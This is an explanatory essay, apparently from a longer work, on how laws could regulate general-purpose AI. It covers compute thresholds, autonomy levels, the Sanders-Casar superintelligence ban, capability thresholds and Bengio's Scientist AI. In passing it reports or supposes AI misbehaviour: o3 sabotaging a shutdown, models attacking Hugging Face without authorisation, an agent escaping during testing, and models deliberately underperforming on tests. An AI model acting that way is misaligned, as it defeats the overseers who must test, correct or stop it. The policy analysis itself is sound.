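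The first is generality. Programs that screen tenants, job applicants and borrowers all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation. One law can address all of them. A general model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and repair software, which raise different concerns, from unsuitable content to insecure code. Its uses share only technical features, such as the model's size. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for the model as a whole tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

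General models are also harder to evaluate. To test a program that predicts sepsis, an evaluator can keep some patients' records out of the training data and compare the program's predictions with what happened to those patients. The evaluator knows what the program is for and which patients it will see, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. A general model has no single purpose to test against, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which Wang and colleagues think are often only loosely connected to performance in real work. One example is the gap between models' scores on medical questions and the results of patients who consulted them.

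The third difference is that general models raise legal questions that earlier systems rarely did, including who owns the material they imitate and what happens to a client's secrets. An agency staffed to find discrimination in lending may have nobody who can answer them. The fourth is that responsibility is spread along a chain of companies. A firm can adapt a base model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know how the firm will use it. In the invented case, the developer could blame the hospital firm for failing to check for errors, and the hospital firm could blame the model.

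Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects, relying sparingly on technical measures, and looking at the whole chain that leads to a harm. For the chemistry agent, that chain includes the companies that sell ingredients, which could refuse a suspicious order no matter what software planned it. This advice is sensible for most accidents and misuse, but it works much less well for the danger in premise 4, because an agent that escapes during testing can cause harm before anyone has put the model to use.

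### Rules for models

The EU regulates general-purpose models directly as well. The AI Act defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers must document their models, give other firms the information they need to build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

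California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. California and New York don't require developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

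All of these duties would apply to the developer in the example. This is an advantage over rules for uses, because only the developer can correct a fault in the model for every customer at once. But California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The failure to notice broken tools could kill several patients in separate incidents and would probably never meet that definition.

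#### What a compute threshold measures

Legislators like training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For a language model it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below California's. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴. It fell below both thresholds, although it competed with models that had used far more compute.

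The same threshold also allows more capable models over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations would be as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. The count of operations usually leaves out the computing a model does to reason through each problem. The threshold also misses small specialised programs, such as the drug-design software that listed thousands of toxic molecules in 2022.

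A threshold can still be a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, just as tax authorities audit large companies more often without assuming that they are all dishonest. But it would be a bad rule to make a model's legality depend on the threshold alone.

### Rules for autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They rank systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls. The examples in the table come from the invented case, not the paper.

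| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarising a patient's letter |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sending a message to a nurse or to the billing office |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Looking up a share price |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Ordering tests until the diagnosis is clear |
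| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writing the program that controls a laboratory robot |

Mitchell and her colleagues see benefits in the lower levels of autonomy and oppose only the highest, at which systems can write and run their own code outside limits set in advance. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People found the mistake by checking other warning systems, and a fully autonomous system would have had nobody to do that.

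Any law based on this would need the qualification about limits. Claude Code writes and runs new code, as did Coscientist, the 2023 chemistry agent. A statute that banned every agent on the bottom row of the table would ban both, even if a person approved each command. If the statute allowed agents that stay within preset limits, people would still disagree about what those limits must be, since a sealed-off computer with a security flaw was also meant to be a limit.

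Autonomy is still a useful target for regulation because it applies across industries and people can change it quickly. A regulator could let the chemistry agent plan any synthesis but require a person to approve the release of dangerous ingredients. This rule would bind the firms that build the scaffolds and set the permissions more than the developer of the base model. The EU already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

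Requiring human approval suits the trading agent less well, because nobody can approve orders that take a fraction of a second. Automatic limits and a switch that cancels all orders protect better there. In the hospital, a rule could require a doctor's signature, but the doctor could still sign without reading. An inspector who looked only at permissions would record low autonomy at a company even if its staff approved everything.

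### A ban on superintelligence

The fourth approach would prohibit a level of capability, regardless of its intended use. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills that would do this in the United States and the United Kingdom. The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

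#### Two definitions

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, three weeks before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published that day, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first was AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in "a broad range" of fields or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The second was AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

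Critics rightly objected that the first definition described human-level AI, since most researchers call a system that merely matches people AGI. A Senate provision for a defence steering committee, reproduced by Congress.wiki, uses almost the same words to define artificial *general* intelligence as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence" across most cognitive tasks. The first definition set a lower bar than that, because it required only "a broad range" of tasks. Today's frontier models already match people at a broad range of tasks, so the ban could have applied to products on sale.

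The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill, so it no longer covers AI that only equals people. Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the House bill's definition in much the same way.

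Suppose a court divided cognitive work into 100 domains. An AI system that equalled people in 60 and did worse in the rest would probably meet the September summary's definition but not the later one. A system slightly better than people in 51 and far worse in the rest would meet both. The later definition also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. Today's best models may already outperform an average adult at most written tasks, but outperforming the leading expert in each field is a much higher standard.

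The criticism therefore still has some force. The revised definition would probably cover AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, and it is much broader than the definition in premise 3, which covers only AI far above the best humans. Sanders and Casar may want this margin of safety, since a ban on only vastly superhuman systems might come too late. But they would then be banning fairly ordinary human-level AI under the more frightening name of superintelligence.

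The definition also doesn't require the system to act autonomously. An earlier bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, defines superintelligence as combining superhuman performance with long periods of autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket's summary. That is closer to Aguirre's view that the danger lies in a combination of properties. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the Secretary of Energy to run a programme for testing advanced AI, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

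#### Banned precursors

The Sanders-Casar bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". "Precursor" here means a warning sign, close to the evidential sense in premise 2. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds recursive self-improvement, evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

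This part of the bill could have the earliest effect. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has the banned traits by the sponsors' own account. The press release supports this reading, since it lists as recent discoveries that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown in a 2025 experiment, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so without authorisation. Deception is an even easier criterion to meet, because a model that bluffs well at poker can deceive humans.

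*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, takes the milder view that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Much would depend on how often a model had to show a trait, and under what conditions. If showing it once in a thousand attempts counted, few frontier models would avoid the ban. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it.

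In the invented case, the precursor rule could shut down all three agents at once. If tests showed that the base model gave real help with chemical weapons, the developer would be in breach, and the hospital would lose its agent because of a skill that no patient or doctor had used.

#### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would impose a temporary pause on models below superintelligence that are trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that covers models the size of Llama 3.1. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. According to The Standard, until the department is fully staffed and has made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy one not already released.

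The three agents could presumably keep running on the version already released. But the ban on modification, read literally, would stop the developer from retraining the model to correct its fault, unless an exception applied. The hospital firm could then only change its own scaffold to work around the fault, and a pause meant to improve safety would have kept a known defect in the model.

The bill sets no date for the end of the pause. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but it was assembled largely from 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay extremely well. If a president or Senate left the department's senior posts empty, that could also prolong the pause, whether or not they supported it.

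Once the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled. It would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers, and it would work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence.

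The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers and people working alone could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Other employees would be barred from the industry for 10 years, according to HK01. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, be dissolved and forfeit its assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The ban on superintelligence would apply to people who own or finance such a system as well as to the engineers who build it.

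Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Others who want regulation think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to the 3 September version in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He accepts a new agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach".

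#### After the November elections

Neither version of the bill is law. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The following day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original supporters in the House, called on the party to put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from its first day in control.

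Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that both bills were still in committee after the election. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee that they would become law, because President Trump could veto them and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Landes also warns against treating the election as a vote on superintelligence. Voters approved about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but mostly because of electricity bills, noise and pressure on local services.

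The administration's policy relies on persuasion. Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for releasing new models, though it includes some national security measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that an order Trump signed in June created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology firms signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

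| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bills in committee | In force | Signed by six companies |
| Approval before release | Required for advanced models | No mandatory licence | Not required |
| If a company refuses | Prison, fines or dissolution | No penalty for declining a licence | No legal penalty |

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump told the United Nations in September that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. If officials used that term for ordinary chatbots, any law against superintelligence would depend even more on how it defined the term.

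Amodei's November outline falls between the ban and the accord. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, independent testing, and government power to block unsafe models. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The waiting period would cover a dangerous use inside AI companies that most rules on uses overlook, but 90 days may be too short to find a well-hidden fault.

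### Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

A law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing particular abilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest focusing on specific capabilities, such as expert virology, sophisticated cyberattacks and fully automated AI research, instead of waiting for something called AGI. Each ability poses a particular danger and might call for a different safeguard.

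In the invented case, the developer wouldn't have to withdraw a model that crossed a threshold for chemical weapons. It could switch off the relevant help for the hospital and the investment firm and offer that help only to laboratories whose identity and purpose it had checked. The duty would fall mainly on the developer and its testers. Such a threshold is more precise than a compute threshold, which treats a model's size as a sign of danger, and it could also cover a small specialised model.

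The main difficulty is proving that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, testers can rule out a success rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail every attempt only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a rate well below 1% could be enough for a criminal who can make thousands of attempts. A better scaffold can also bring out abilities that the testers missed, and a model might do badly on purpose if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

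High scores can also be misleading, as the trial with laboratory novices suggested. A threshold based on exam questions might restrict a harmless model, but testing models on real laboratory work would take months and could itself be dangerous.

### General AI without agency

Bengio and colleagues propose removing the other ingredient. Their Scientist AI, the alternative to agents introduced earlier, would have two parts. One would produce theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would be a probability based on several theories, not just the most likely one.

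That matters most when the system checks somebody else's agent. For a proposed action, it would calculate

P(harm) = Σ P(T) × P(harm | T),

adding up the chance of harm under each theory T, weighted by how probable the theory is given the data. Suppose the chemistry agent wants to heat a mixture. One theory, with a probability of 95%, puts the chance of an explosion at 0.1%. Another, with a probability of 5%, puts it at 40%. The total is about 2.1%, so a rule that blocked anything above 1% would stop the agent. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would have allowed it to continue.

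The hospital could use a Scientist AI directly, since a doctor often needs an opinion more than an assistant that acts. The investment firm still needs something that trades, so it could use a Scientist AI only as a check. A law that favoured this design would regulate systems that combine general ability with independent action, but would still let people build very capable systems that only answer questions. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, however, a Scientist AI that exceeded people across most domains would be illegal, even though its designers intend it as protection against dangerous agents.

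It would be hard to keep such a system from becoming an agent, as language models did once companies gave them scaffolds. A scaffold for a Scientist AI might take only an afternoon to write. Developers could watch for that if they sold access through their own servers, but not if they released the model for anyone to download. No one has shown that the method works at full scale, either. There are far too many possible theories to add up exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and its estimates would be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where people most needed a warning.
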